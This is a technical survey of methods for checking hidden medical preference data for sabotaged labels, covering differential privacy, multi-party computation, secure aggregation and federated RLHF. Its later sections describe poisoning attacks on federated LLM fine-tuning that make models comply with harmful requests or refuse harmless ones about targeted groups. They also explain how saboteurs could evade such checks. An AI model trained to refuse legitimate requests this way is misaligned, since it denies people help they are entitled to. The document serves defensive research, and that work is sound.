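Tomášik and colleagues keep such summaries private by adding differentially private noise to each result before it leaves the hospital. They tested their system on invented records for 1,000 patients, with errors added deliberately, and not on preference data. The system ran nine checks, most with a privacy budget ε of 0.2, and capped the total budget at 2.0. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which at ε = 0.2 is about seven patients, or 0.7 percentage points for a group of 1,000.

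| Share of patients with the fault | True value | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid diagnosis code | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| No recorded condition | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| Duplicate patient ID | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| Missing gender | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| Diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient's sex | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The reported counts for common faults were close to the true counts. The rarest fault, a diagnosis such as prostate cancer in a woman, affected one patient but was reported as affecting seven. A reader can still conclude that the rate is below 1%, but can't distinguish one case from several. These figures come from a single run, and the noise would be different in another run.

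Checks on small groups fail for the same reason. The noise depends on ε and not on the number of patients, so it is large relative to a small count. With ten patients and an ε of 1, the standard deviation is 14 percentage points, and a field that is 90% valid could easily appear as 70%. Tomášik and colleagues suggest reporting only on groups above a minimum size, for example 30, or combining sites or time periods. Thirty is too few at the budget they used, since an ε of 0.2 would give a standard deviation of 24 points. Breaking a result down by age or diagnosis increases the error, because each group is smaller and, in their system, gets only a share of the budget.

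Noise matters much less for a hospital with 10,000 preference pairs. At an ε of 0.2, it would move the hospital's disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, provided each patient contributes only one pair. If some patients contribute twenty, the hospital needs twenty times as much noise to protect them.

### Synthetic examples that the developer can read

A developer may be able to see from a percentage that something is wrong, but not what it is. Engineers usually find out by reading examples. As a substitute, the data holder can train a generative model on its records under differential privacy and let the developer read what the model generates.

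In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019), Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this at Google on two planted bugs. The first was in text from 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. It joined the first two words in 10% of sentences, so the software no longer recognised them. A developer would notice a rise in unknown words but not the cause. The researchers trained a small model only on the unknown words. Its most probable outputs were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle" without the bug, but "i have" and "i am" with it. The space inside a supposed single word revealed the fault. The privacy guarantee was weak, with an ε of 9.22.

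The second bug inverted the brightness of handwriting images on half of the users' phones. The researchers trained one image generator on users for whom the handwriting recogniser worked well and another on those for whom it worked badly. The generated characters were crude, but the two sets visibly had opposite colours. The experiment gave users almost no privacy, because with only 3,400 of them the researchers could add very little noise. They calculate that an app with two million users could achieve the same quality with an ε between 1.5 and 2.4, but twenty hospitals have far fewer patients than that.

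In principle, a hospital could also train a generator on only the preference pairs that the checking model flags as suspicious. The developer could then read the generator's output for a common theme. But Augenstein and colleagues warn that a bug is still hard to find this way if it affects only a small part of the data. Their bugs affected 10% of sentences and half of all phones, while the 800 flips in the example are 0.4% of the pool.

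Text generators are much better than they were in 2019. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, finds that fine-tuning a language model under differential privacy gives the best synthetic text if there is enough private data and computing power. Another approach, private evolution, needs less computing power and never trains on the records. A public model writes samples, the data holders report privately which samples resemble their data, and the model writes more samples like those.

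Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this feedback into preference pairs, in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*. Their method, POPri, works in rounds:

1. A central server has Llama 3 8B write ten samples for each of 1,800 prompts.
2. Each data holder measures how similar every sample is, on average, to its own text, limits the size of its list of scores and adds noise.
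3. The server receives only the combined scores. For each prompt, it takes the best-scoring sample as the preferred response and the fifth-best as the rejected one.
4. The server trains the model on these pairs with DPO, and the next round begins.

Hou and colleagues judged the synthetic text by how well a small model trained on it predicted the next word of real abstracts from the biology site bioRxiv. With an ε of 1, the small model predicted the word correctly 68.6% of the time. It reached 60.6% with no training on such text and 72.2% when trained on the private abstracts. It reached 66.3% with ordinary private evolution and 61.7% with private federated learning. In each round of their method, a data holder sends back 18,000 numbers, compared with 82 million in federated learning.

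POPri makes better training text, but nobody has shown that it makes faults easier to find. The data holders can only choose among samples that the public model writes. Hou and colleagues give the example of a model that writes only English when some holders have only Spanish text, so those holders would have to vote on irrelevant samples. Similarly, voting can't reveal a hospital's peculiar error if the public model never produces it. Fine-tuning on the records themselves doesn't have this limit, though it takes more resources.

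Synthetic text can also be unsafe to release. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) reports that an attacker who sees only the synthetic text can often tell whether a planted record was in the training data, and can sometimes reconstruct much of it. For private evolution, *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) reports that practical attacks fall well short of the theoretical worst case, but come closer to it when the private data consists of random strings. Hospitals should rely on the stated ε rather than on how harmless the samples look.

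### The twenty hospitals

In the invented example, the affected hospital reports 29% disagreement and the others about 25%. The gap is about nine times the standard error of 0.43 percentage points, so random variation in the labels can't explain it.

Differences between honest hospitals can produce a reported rate of 29%. If their true rates vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points, because some treat more contested cases, the chance that at least one of twenty reports 29% or more is about 40%. Two points is a modest assumption given the spread that Pan and colleagues found across public datasets.

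Breaking the disputes down by annotator helps a great deal. If one person labeled 1,000 of the affected hospital's pairs and flipped 800 of them, the checking model would dispute 65% of that person's labels and 25% of their colleagues'. Differences between hospitals don't affect this comparison, because the colleagues work with similar patients. A saboteur who spread the flips across several accounts would be harder to spot.

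The hospitals could also remove every disputed pair. That would cut the flipped labels from 800 to 200 but also discard 49,800 correct labels, a quarter of the pool. It would tend to remove the cases on which physicians disagree with the checking model, where their expertise may matter most. The 200 remaining coordinated flips would still be four times the number of bad demonstrations that planted a backdoor in some fine-tuning experiments.

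### False reports

All these figures depend on the hospital's honesty. A malicious hospital can report 2,500 disagreements instead of 2,900, alter the program, or run it on only the 9,200 correct pairs. It can also train the synthetic-text generator on only those pairs. None of this requires skill in cryptography, and the report would look like those from the other nineteen hospitals. Even honest managers could pass on a false report if the employee who flipped the labels also runs the check.

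Differential privacy makes it a little easier for the hospital to lie, because it can blame small discrepancies between reports on the random noise. The developer could hide pairs with known flips in the program and check whether the report counts them, but the hospital controls the computer and can process those pairs honestly while leaving out its own pairs. Secure hardware can sign a statement of which code ran, which would expose an altered program but not a substituted dataset.

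## Comparing a hidden dataset with a reference

To find out whether a hospital's data covers the right cases for a model, someone has to compare its records with other data, such as the other hospitals' records or a dataset the developer already trusts. The hospitals can release summaries to compare, or they can let a program compare the encrypted records.

### Statistical fingerprints

A statistical fingerprint is a summary of a dataset's distribution that others can compare with their own data without seeing its records. The simplest kind is a histogram, which might count the prompts in each medical specialty or the responses of each length.

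A hospital can use embeddings to summarize what its texts are about, which a histogram of lengths doesn't show. An embedding model turns each text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The hospital then reports moments of these lists, such as the mean, which reflects the typical content, and the variances, which show how much the texts differ. A children's hospital would have an unusual mean, and a hospital whose annotators pasted in chatbot answers might have unusually small variances.

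None of these summaries involves the labels. Counting the labels wouldn't reveal random flips either. The order of the two responses in a preference pair is usually random, so the first response is preferred in about half the pairs with or without flips. A useful fingerprint has to relate the labels to some feature of the responses, for example by reporting how often annotators preferred the longer one.

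Suppose annotators at an honest hospital in the twenty-hospital example prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs. The table shows how flipping 800 of 10,000 pairs would change that figure.

| Which 800 labels someone flips | Longer response preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| A random selection | 58.4% |
| Only labels that favoured the longer response | 52.0% |
| 400 that favoured the longer response and 400 that favoured the shorter | 60.0% |

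Chance alone gives this share a standard error of about half a percentage point. The random flips lower it by about three standard errors, but a slightly different mix of patients could do the same. Flips against long answers would be easy to detect. Balanced flips don't change the share, and they don't change any summary of the text either, since flipping a label doesn't alter the text. Comparing more features makes the flips harder to balance, but a saboteur who knows the features and can choose from thousands of pairs can probably come close.

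### The precedent in clinical trials

Organisers of clinical trials have compared sites this way for years, and call it central statistical monitoring. A large drug trial may run at hundreds of hospitals that follow the same protocol, so their data should look broadly alike. For *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011) wrote programs that look for suspicious last digits, visits dated on weekends or holidays, values too close to the average and odd correlations between variables. Unlike a developer, a trial organiser can read individual records, but many of these tests need only summaries that each hospital could compute itself.

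The Second European Stroke Prevention Study, which ran at 60 centres from 1989 to 1995, is a rare test case because investigators confirmed fraud at one of them. That centre had enrolled 438 of the 7,040 patients, most of whom were real but never received the drugs. For *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021), an analyst who didn't know which centre it was ran 838 statistical tests on each one. The software averages a centre's p-values on a logarithmic scale, giving less weight to tests that overlap. It then estimates the probability p of getting such a low average by chance, and converts it to an inconsistency score:

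score = −log₁₀(p)

A score above 1.3 means that p is below 0.05, and the software flags the centre.

The fraudulent centre scored 4.14, the second-highest score in the trial. Its blood pressure readings varied too little, and it had reported no minor side effects. When de Viron and colleagues replayed the trial, the software flagged this centre using data up to May 1991, thirteen months before the organisers' suspicions led to a detailed statistical assessment. But the centre with the highest score, 5.0, scored high because its patients were older and sicker. Three other centres scored just above the threshold, about as many as chance alone would produce among 60 centres.

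Measuring how often the approach works takes more than one known fraud. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviews 30 reports on methods for identifying problem sites. In one experiment, physicians invented patient data for 7 of a trial's 178 sites. The most sensitive run flagged six of the seven, but it also flagged 39 of the 171 honest sites, so fewer than one in seven flagged sites had invented data. On a smaller version of the trial, the same approach found three of the seven and flagged eight honest sites. In another experiment, analysts found one of three sites with invented data.

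Only one study in the review was designed in advance to compare flagged sites with unflagged ones, and it used fixed warning thresholds rather than statistical tests. Inspectors found serious problems at 37 of 42 flagged sites and 34 of 42 unflagged ones, so the flags did little to distinguish the sites with serious problems. Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method was yet reliable enough for wider use.

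Some evidence suggests that following up on flags improves the data. De Viron, Trotta and colleagues studied 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials in *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (2024). After the trial teams investigated, 83% of the sites had lower inconsistency scores. In two older trials without monitoring, scores also fell at 56% of the sites that the software would have flagged, so part of the 83% probably reflects drift back toward the average. A lower score also shows only that a site has become more like the others. Several of the researchers in both studies work for CluePoints, which makes the software.

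Preference data would probably be harder to monitor than trial data, because a preference label has only two possible values and, according to the stroke-trial study, continuous measurements reveal more than categories do. The study also cautions that the method may miss a fault that affects more than 20% of the data. If five of the twenty hospitals hired the same careless labeling firm, the affected share would exceed that level. Careful fabrication may be undetectable, since invented patient records can be statistically plausible enough to raise no flags, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

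### Computing on data that neither side can read

A more detailed fingerprint catches more faults but also reveals more about patients. Multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography, avoids part of this trade-off by letting several parties compute a result from their joint data and learn only that result. They can therefore compare every record and reveal a single number.

One common technique is secret sharing, in which each party splits its number into random pieces, called shares, that add up to it. In this example, arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. A hospital holds the number 7 and the developer holds 12. The hospital picks 58 at random, keeps it, and sends the developer 49, because 58 + 49 = 107, which ends in 07. The developer splits 12 in the same way, keeping 31 and sending 81. Each side receives a number that was equally likely to be anything from 0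 to 99, so it learns nothing about the other side's number.

To add the two hidden numbers, each side adds the shares it holds. To multiply them, the two sides also need shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. A separate protocol or a trusted helper supplies these shares in advance, and neither side knows a, b or c. In the example, a is 23, b is 4 and c is 92.

| | Hospital's share | Developer's share | Total, last two digits |
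|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's number | 58 | 49 | 07 |
| Developer's number | 81 | 31 | 12 |
| Their sum | 39 | 80 | 19 |
| a | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| b | 71 | 33 | 04 |
| c = a × b | 15 | 77 | 92 |
| Their product | 59 | 25 | 84 |

The two sides first use their shares to reveal 7 − a, which is 84 modulo 100, and 12 − b, which is 8. These differences give nothing away because a and b are random. The product of the hidden numbers is then

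7 × 12 = c + 84·b + 8·a + 84·8

Each side computes the first three terms from its own shares of a, b and c, and the developer adds the last term. The hospital gets 59 and the developer gets 25, which add up to 84. Real systems use a much larger modulus and combine many such steps to run whole machine-learning programs, with approximations for functions that additions and multiplications can't compute exactly. This is far slower than ordinary computing.

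The protection covers the inputs and intermediate steps, but not what someone can deduce from the result. If the two sides reveal their sum, 19, the developer can subtract its own 12 and recover the hospital's 7. The result should therefore combine thousands of records.

### SecureKL: can a classifier tell the datasets apart?

Fuentes, Xu and Chen (2025), in *Dataset-to-Dataset Evaluation Before (and Without) Sharing Data*, used multi-party computation to compare two hospitals' datasets. Their method, SecureKL, is meant for a hospital that wants to add another hospital's records to its own training data and has to choose a partner. It takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which it approximates in three steps:

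1. Both hospitals split their records into shares. Each record's label goes in as one more column of data.
2. Working only on shares, they train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict which hospital a record came from.
3. They average the classifier's predictions over the first hospital's records and reveal only that average.

If p(x, y) is the predicted probability that a record with features x and label y came from the first hospital, and that hospital has n records, the formula is

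score = (1/n) · Σ p(x, y), summed over the first hospital's records

When the datasets are the same size, a score of about 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart. A score near 1 means they differ a lot.

Fuentes and colleagues tested SecureKL on real intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals, using 3,000 records from each. Each hospital ranked the other 11 by score. On average, the rankings closely matched those from the same calculation without encryption, with a mean correlation of 0.908 and a range of 0.69 to 1.0 across the hospitals.

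The scores only weakly predicted which data would help. For each pairing, the researchers added 1,500 of the partner's records to 1,500 of the hospital's own and trained a model to predict which patients would die. They measured the change in AUC, here the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The correlation between score and improvement was −0.18, so more similar partners helped slightly more, but similarity explained only about 3% of the variation. At one hospital, less similar partners tended to help more, though with 11 partners that could be chance.

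The 0.908 also does not reflect one limitation of encryption. The encryption software lacked the training algorithm that earlier researchers had used for this score, so Fuentes and colleagues used a simpler one both with and without encryption. An earlier version of the paper, *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (2025), reports a correlation of −0.28 between the actual improvements and the scores from the original algorithm, run without encryption.

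Instead of using encryption, a hospital often shares a small sample of its data. Fuentes and colleagues say 1% is common in some contracts. The table compares the average gain in AUC when each hospital chose its partners by SecureKL, by the same score computed on a readable sample, or by similarity in patients' gender or age.

| How the hospital chose | One partner | Two partners | Three partners |
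|---|---|---|---|
| SecureKL, all 3,000 records hidden | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| Sample of 300 records | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Sample of 30 records | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Gender | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Age | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

With two or three partners, SecureKL had the highest average, and every hospital's model improved. With one partner, matching on gender did better, and SecureKL's choice made the model worse at 2 of the 12 hospitals. These differences are all small compared with the variation between hospitals (standard deviations of around 0.02). In a second test, on predicting incomes in 15 US states, SecureKL had the lowest average gain with three partners. SecureKL lets a hospital keep its sample private with little or no loss of accuracy, but it hasn't been shown to choose partners much better than a hospital could by using a sample of 300 records.

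SecureKL can also miss flipped labels, because a logistic regression on these columns detects only differences between averages. If training starts by giving every record a probability of 50%, the first step changes the weights in proportion to the gap between the two datasets' average records. If there is no gap, the weights never change and the score stays at 0.5. Suppose someone relabels 400 patients who died as survivors and 400 survivors as deaths. Every column keeps the same average, so the score doesn't change. To detect the flips, the hospitals would need to add columns that multiply the features by the label.

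### Estimating whether the data would help

A developer usually cares less about how similar the data is than about whether training on it would improve the model. Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun (2022), in *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing*, estimate this with an influence function, the tool that Min and colleagues used to find flipped labels. Min and colleagues applied it to pairs on which the reward model had already trained. Xu and colleagues apply it to data that the model hasn't seen, and so call it a forward influence function:

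estimated change in loss = −gᵀ · H⁻¹ · (1/n) · Σ ∇ℓ(i)

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the developer's own test set, H describes the curvature of the loss on its existing training data, and ∇ℓ(i) is the current model's loss gradient on hidden record i. A negative result means the hidden data should lower the test loss.

The developer can compute g and H⁻¹ from its own data without encryption, and reuse them for every hospital. Only the gradients of the hidden records and one final multiplication have to be computed on shares. According to Xu and colleagues, the encrypted part takes about as much computation as a single training pass over the hidden data. Training a model under encryption to see whether it improves takes many passes (16 in their comparison), and the developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate without seeing how training is going.

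To test the method on mislabeled data, the researchers divided a set of handwritten digits into ten parts and swapped the labels of 1s and 7s with a probability that ranged from 10% in the first part to 100% in the last. The influence estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the amount of mislabeling. Encrypted training with the same computing time had a correlation between 0.61 and 0.96, depending on the learning rate. With four times the computing time and a well-chosen learning rate, its correlation was 1.0.

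A cruder measure, the size of the hidden data's gradient, shows how poorly the model predicts the data. It ranked the ten parts in the wrong order, with the most mislabeled one at the top. The model predicts bad labels poorly, but it also does so for valuable cases that are unfamiliar to it.

A second test used 100 datasets of 30 breast cancer records each. The researchers flipped labels between benign and malignant, at rates that rose across the datasets up to 50%. The estimates still had a correlation of 0.84 with the improvement from retraining, compared with 0.88 when no labels were flipped.

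These experiments rank datasets by quality, but a developer also has to decide which ones to reject. Xu and colleagues suggest rejecting data that would make the model worse. In the twenty-hospital example, the affected hospital's data might well pass that test. If the developer's reward model already has a score gap of 2 on every pair, correct labels push the scores further apart with a strength of 0.12. Flipping 8% of the labels at random lowers the average push to 0.04. The affected hospital's data would look much worse than the data from the other nineteen, but it would still appear to improve the model.

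The estimate also depends on the developer's test set. If no test pair contains a backdoor's trigger, flips that teach the model to respond to the trigger will barely affect the estimate. The estimate can also be unreliable for data unlike the developer's own. In one experiment, the developer's training images showed ten times as many planes as cars, and its test set had equal numbers of each. Across hidden datasets with every mixture of the two, the estimates ranked usefulness well, with a correlation of 0.92. Among datasets with more than 55% cars, which could make up for the developer's shortage of car images, the correlation was only 0.25.

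### What the hospital feeds in

Both methods assume honest-but-curious parties. Fuentes and colleagues say they assume no malice because each hospital wants to offer its real data. A malicious hospital could leave its flipped pairs out of the computation, just as it could with a program that the developer sends. Stricter protocols force every party to compute correctly, but they can't force anyone to supply the right data. If anything, encryption makes a substitution harder to notice, because nobody outside the hospital sees the input.

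Multi-party computation has one advantage over a program that the developer sends to the hospital. Xu and colleagues' method also hides the developer's model and test set, so a saboteur can't easily choose flips that cancel out on the test set.

Repeated comparisons weaken the privacy of both sides. If a hospital answers many queries about the same records, a determined party could reconstruct some of the data from the scores. Xu and colleagues suggest revealing only whether the result passes a threshold agreed in advance. Fuentes and colleagues suggest adding differentially private noise to the result.

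### From tables to preference pairs

The experiments with both methods used simple models on tables of numbers and small images. Running a language model under encryption would take far more computation. A developer could avoid most of the extra computation by having the hospital run the language model unencrypted on its own computers and encrypt only the output.

A reward model can be divided into two parts. The larger part turns each response into a few thousand features, and the last step adds them up with learned weights to give the score. The hospital would run the larger part on both responses in a pair, subtract the rejected response's features from the preferred one's, and split the result into shares. When only the last step's weights can change, the Bradley-Terry loss on these differences has a single minimum. Xu and colleagues designed their method for this kind of problem.

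With 4,096 features, inverting H takes about 70 billion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The hidden input for 10,000 pairs would be about 41 million numbers. The main drawbacks are that the developer has to give the hospital most of its reward model, and that the hospital can compute the features wrongly without anyone noticing.

SecureKL could use the same differences. Flipping a label reverses the sign of every number in that pair's difference, so 800 random flips at the affected hospital would shrink its average difference by 16%. The classifier could detect this change unless the flips cancelled out. It would also flag an honest hospital whose physicians prefer shorter or more cautious answers.

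The developer also needs a suitable reference. Public preference data is easy to get, but the physicians in the ClinAlign study often disagreed with ordinary users' choices, so a comparison with public labels could make a hospital's good data look faulty. Pairs that other physicians have labeled for the developer would be better if they cover similar patients. The developer could also compare each hospital with the other nineteen, as clinical trials do with their sites, but only if most of the hospitals have sound data. When a site stands out in a trial, the organiser can visit it and read the patients' records, which the developer isn't allowed to do.

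## Secure aggregation and what it hides from the developer

A developer can also leave the preference pairs with the hospitals during training. In federated learning, each hospital sends the developer's server only its changes to the model, called updates, and the server combines them. Any check at this stage therefore has to work on the updates. But *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) warns that attackers can reconstruct the private records from these updates. Hospitals can prevent this with secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of their updates, but then the developer can't tell which hospital sent a bad update.

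### Training on preferences that stay where they are

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, developed two methods for federated RLHF. The simpler one, FedBis, works as follows:

1. Each participant trains a selector on its own preference pairs. This is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and answers "A" or "B". Every pair goes in twice, once in each order, so the selector can't learn to favour a position.
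2. The participants send their updated selectors to a server, which takes a weighted average and sends the result back. This repeats for 500 rounds, with five or ten participants in each.
3. The server has a language model write several responses to prompts of its own, labels them with the finished selector, and trains the language model on these labels with DPO.

The participants send only an adapter, which is a small set of weights added to the selector. The rest of the selector stays fixed. The final model never trains directly on the participants' pairs. An auditor could test the selector separately before anyone uses it, as with the reward model in ordinary RLHF.

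FedBiscuit, the second method, trains three or five selectors and combines their choices by vote. Periodically, each participant measures how well every selector predicts the participant's held-out labels and reports the losses. The server then assigns each participant to a selector that fits its labels well, while keeping the groups equal in size. Wu and colleagues wanted to accommodate participants with different preferences and to make it harder for the language model to exploit one selector's mistakes.

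In a test on summarising posts, the 53 participants were the annotators who had labeled the data. Llama 2 7B's summaries beat human-written ones 76.8% of the time before this training, 91.9% after FedBis and 90.8% after FedBiscuit with three selectors. Averaging models trained with DPO at each site gave only 77.0%. In a question-answering test with 200 simulated participants, FedBiscuit did slightly better than FedBis, by about the margin of error. Wu and colleagues point out that the summary annotators had met to agree on standards, so there was less disagreement for the groups to accommodate.

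With three selectors, twenty hospitals would form groups of six or seven, and if a saboteur corrupted one selector, the other two could outvote it. But the method can't distinguish sabotage from an unusual preference, and a malicious hospital could report false losses to choose its group. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that DPO converges when training is spread over many institutions, but notes that whether the learned preferences are correct depends on robustness to adversarial participants.

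### How the masks cancel

*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes the original secure aggregation protocol, proposed by researchers at Google. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, using a key exchange that hides it from eavesdroppers. One participant adds the number to its data and the other subtracts it, so it cancels out in the total.

Suppose three hospitals want to reveal only their total number of disagreements with the checking model. Hospital A, the affected one, has 2,900, and B and C have 2,500 each. Only the last four digits of any result count.

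| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Total, last four digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 2,900 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 7,900 |
| Mask of A and B | +4,217 | −4,217 | | 0 |
| Mask of A and C | +8,350 | | −8,350 | 0 |
| Mask of B and C | | +1,906 | −1,906 | 0 |
| Number sent | 5,467 | 0,189 | 2,244 | 7,900 |

The server receives only the bottom row. Each number in it could stand for any count, but together they give the right total. For a model update, the hospitals mask every weight in the same way. Each pair of hospitals can expand one short shared seed into as many random numbers as it needs, so they don't have to exchange millions of masks.

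If C's connection fails before it sends its number, the server holds 5,467 + 189 = 5,656, which still contains the two masks that C should have cancelled. To make these masks removable, the hospitals split every seed into shares beforehand and distribute them, as *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) explains. They use Shamir's secret sharing, in which a set number of shares, called the threshold, is enough to rebuild the secret. With a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each hospital holds a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but a single point reveals nothing about the secret. A and B can therefore rebuild C's seeds, and the server removes 8,350 and 1,906 to get 5,400, the correct total for A and B.

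But C's message may only have been late. If 2,244 now arrives, the server can add back the pairwise masks it has learned and recover C's 2,500. To prevent this, each hospital also adds a private mask known only to itself. If C's private mask is 6,033, C sends 8,277 instead of 2,244. Adding back the pairwise masks then gives 8,533, and the server cannot recover 2,500 from that without the private mask. The hospitals also hold shares of one another's private masks. They help the server rebuild the pairwise masks of each hospital that has dropped out and the private mask of every other hospital, but never both for the same hospital.

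A malicious server could try to get both by pretending that a hospital has dropped out. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses a similar risk in a scheme where selected participants do the unmasking. It caps the number of participants that the server may list as missing at about half the threshold. More participants may drop out while the others are repairing the sum, and *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) handles this with further rounds of repair. The scheme in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) recovers the sum for any combination of dropouts within set limits. These problems matter more for thousands of phones than for twenty hospitals with reliable servers.

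*Vision Paper* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) states that nobody has yet integrated secure aggregation with preference training, and that doing so would require new protocols. The obstacle looks small for FedBis, at least, because the server only needs a weighted sum of adapters, and each hospital could apply its own weight before adding the masks.

### What the sum conceals

If all twenty hospitals in the invented example report their disagreements through secure aggregation, the developer learns that the checking model disagrees with 50,400 of 200,000 labels. That is 25.2%, compared with the 25% expected if nobody had flipped any labels. The standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, so the difference is two standard errors, whereas it was nine at the affected hospital alone.

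A deviation of two standard errors might still justify a closer look if the developer knew that the rate should be exactly 25%. The other nineteen hospitals previously supplied that baseline, but now the developer sees only a sum that includes them. If honest hospitals' rates have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the average of twenty has a standard deviation of 0.45 points, more than twice the effect of the flips. A developer who did become suspicious also could not tell which hospital to investigate.

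Secure aggregation also disables the standard defences against malicious participants in federated learning, known as robust aggregation rules. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, describe the main ones:

- The median rule takes the middle value among the participants for each weight in the model.
- The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest few values for each weight and averages the rest.
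- Krum keeps the update closest to its neighbours. With twenty hospitals and one suspected attacker, it adds up each update's squared distances to the 17 nearest others and picks the update with the smallest total.
- FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small trusted dataset. An update's weight in the average is the cosine of the angle between the two, or zero if the cosine is negative.

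None of these can work from a total. Three hospitals that send 2, 2 and 2 produce the same total as three that send 0, 0 and 6, but the median is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### Attacks by participants

How much a developer loses by giving up these rules depends on how well they work, and they have worked poorly for language models. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, gave each of ten participants 500 demonstrations. Seven trained Llama 2 7B on ordinary conversations with chatbots, and three trained it to comply with harmful requests. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, ran similar attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful demonstrations either came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or were generated by a language model. The table shows the share of answers to harmful prompts that an automated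 judge rated safe.

| | No attack | 3 of 10 attack | Best standard rule | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, BeaverTails | 66% | 26% | 28% | 84% |
| Ye and colleagues, generated data | 66% | 11% | 17% | 83% |
| Tao and colleagues, BeaverTails | 76% | 15% | 21% | 77% |
| Tao and colleagues, generated data | 76% | 12% | 15% | 79% |

The server in these experiments saw every update, yet none of the standard rules (six in the first study, seven in the second) restored more than a few points of safety. Ye and colleagues think this is because both kinds of data teach the model to answer in detail and not to refuse, so the updates look alike. In a run with four attackers, Krum gave no weight to two of the honest participants. The attack also barely changed the model's score on a general test of helpfulness.

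For one of the new defences in the last column, Tao and colleagues train a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise malicious updates from changes in the adapter's first layer. The probe kept the model about as safe as it was without an attack, even when half the participants were malicious. However, they trained it on updates from the same sources of harmful data that the attackers used. It also needs the adapters' random starting values, and a probe for one model may not work on another. Most importantly, it requires access to each participant's own update, which secure aggregation would hide.

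Ye and colleagues instead repair the combined model after training. They fine-tune it on 1,000 examples that mix refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to normal ones. This works just as well when the server sees only sums, but its success depended heavily on the examples. When the examples came from an existing dataset instead of an outside language model, only 34 to 44% of the model's answers were safe. The developer must also know what kind of behaviour to correct.

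That is harder when the attack makes a model refuse questions it should answer. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025), one of ten participants trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmless requests about a chosen group or topic, such as men, lawyers or the Democratic Party. The combined model then refused 59% of such requests, or 66% if the attacker also altered the training objective. It refused fewer than 10% of requests on other topics. With two attackers, refusals on the chosen topic rose to 95–98%. Four defences, two of which try to identify and remove malicious updates, reduced this only to 91–97%.

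According to Al Mamun and colleagues, this is because the model has already learned to refuse, so the attacker only has to extend that behaviour to one more topic. The malicious updates were closer to the previous round's model than the honest ones were. In a test outside federated learning, a classifier that inspects adapter weights labelled all ten of their poisoned adapters harmless, although its training data included others poisoned in the same way. Tao and colleagues' probe would therefore probably miss such an attack.

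Al Mamun and colleagues also report that existing defences stopped attacks with triggers and attacks that made the model comply with harmful requests. In the other two studies, defences did not stop the harmful-request attacks, perhaps because three of the ten participants were malicious instead of two.

A medical model could fail in the same way. In centralised training, Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data and then fine-tuned a model on conversations between doctors and patients. It refused 23% of medical questions from patients who said they were South Asian, and very few of the same questions from other patients.

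All three studies used demonstrations, not preference pairs, and in the federated attacks described here, the malicious participants held at least a tenth of the data. The 800 flips in the invented example are only 0.4% of the data, so they would affect an update far less. Against attacks like the one in the example, a developer may not lose much by giving up the standard rules, but it loses more by giving up the hospital-by-hospital comparison of disagreement rates and any probe trained on attacks it expects.

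### Proving that an update is small

Secure aggregation on its own allows a cruder attack. In a plain average of twenty updates, each hospital has a weight of one twentieth. A malicious hospital can multiply its update by twenty to cancel this out, and nobody will see that it is too large.

*PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021) limits the size of each participant's update without revealing it, using two servers that must not collude. Each participant splits its update into two random shares and sends one to each server. The servers use multi-party computation to check that the update is within the size limit, and learn only whether it passes. They then sum the updates and add noise for differential privacy, which also reduces the influence of any one participant.

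With a single server, each participant can supply a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update is within the limit. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) made this faster by adding up updates in two layers. Each participant encrypts its update with its own key and sends it to the server, which can add the encrypted updates together and decrypt the total with the sum of the keys. Participants therefore need to secret-share only their keys, which are much shorter than the updates, among a committee drawn from the participants. Each participant also proves that it encrypted its update correctly, that the shares match its key, and that the update is within the limit.

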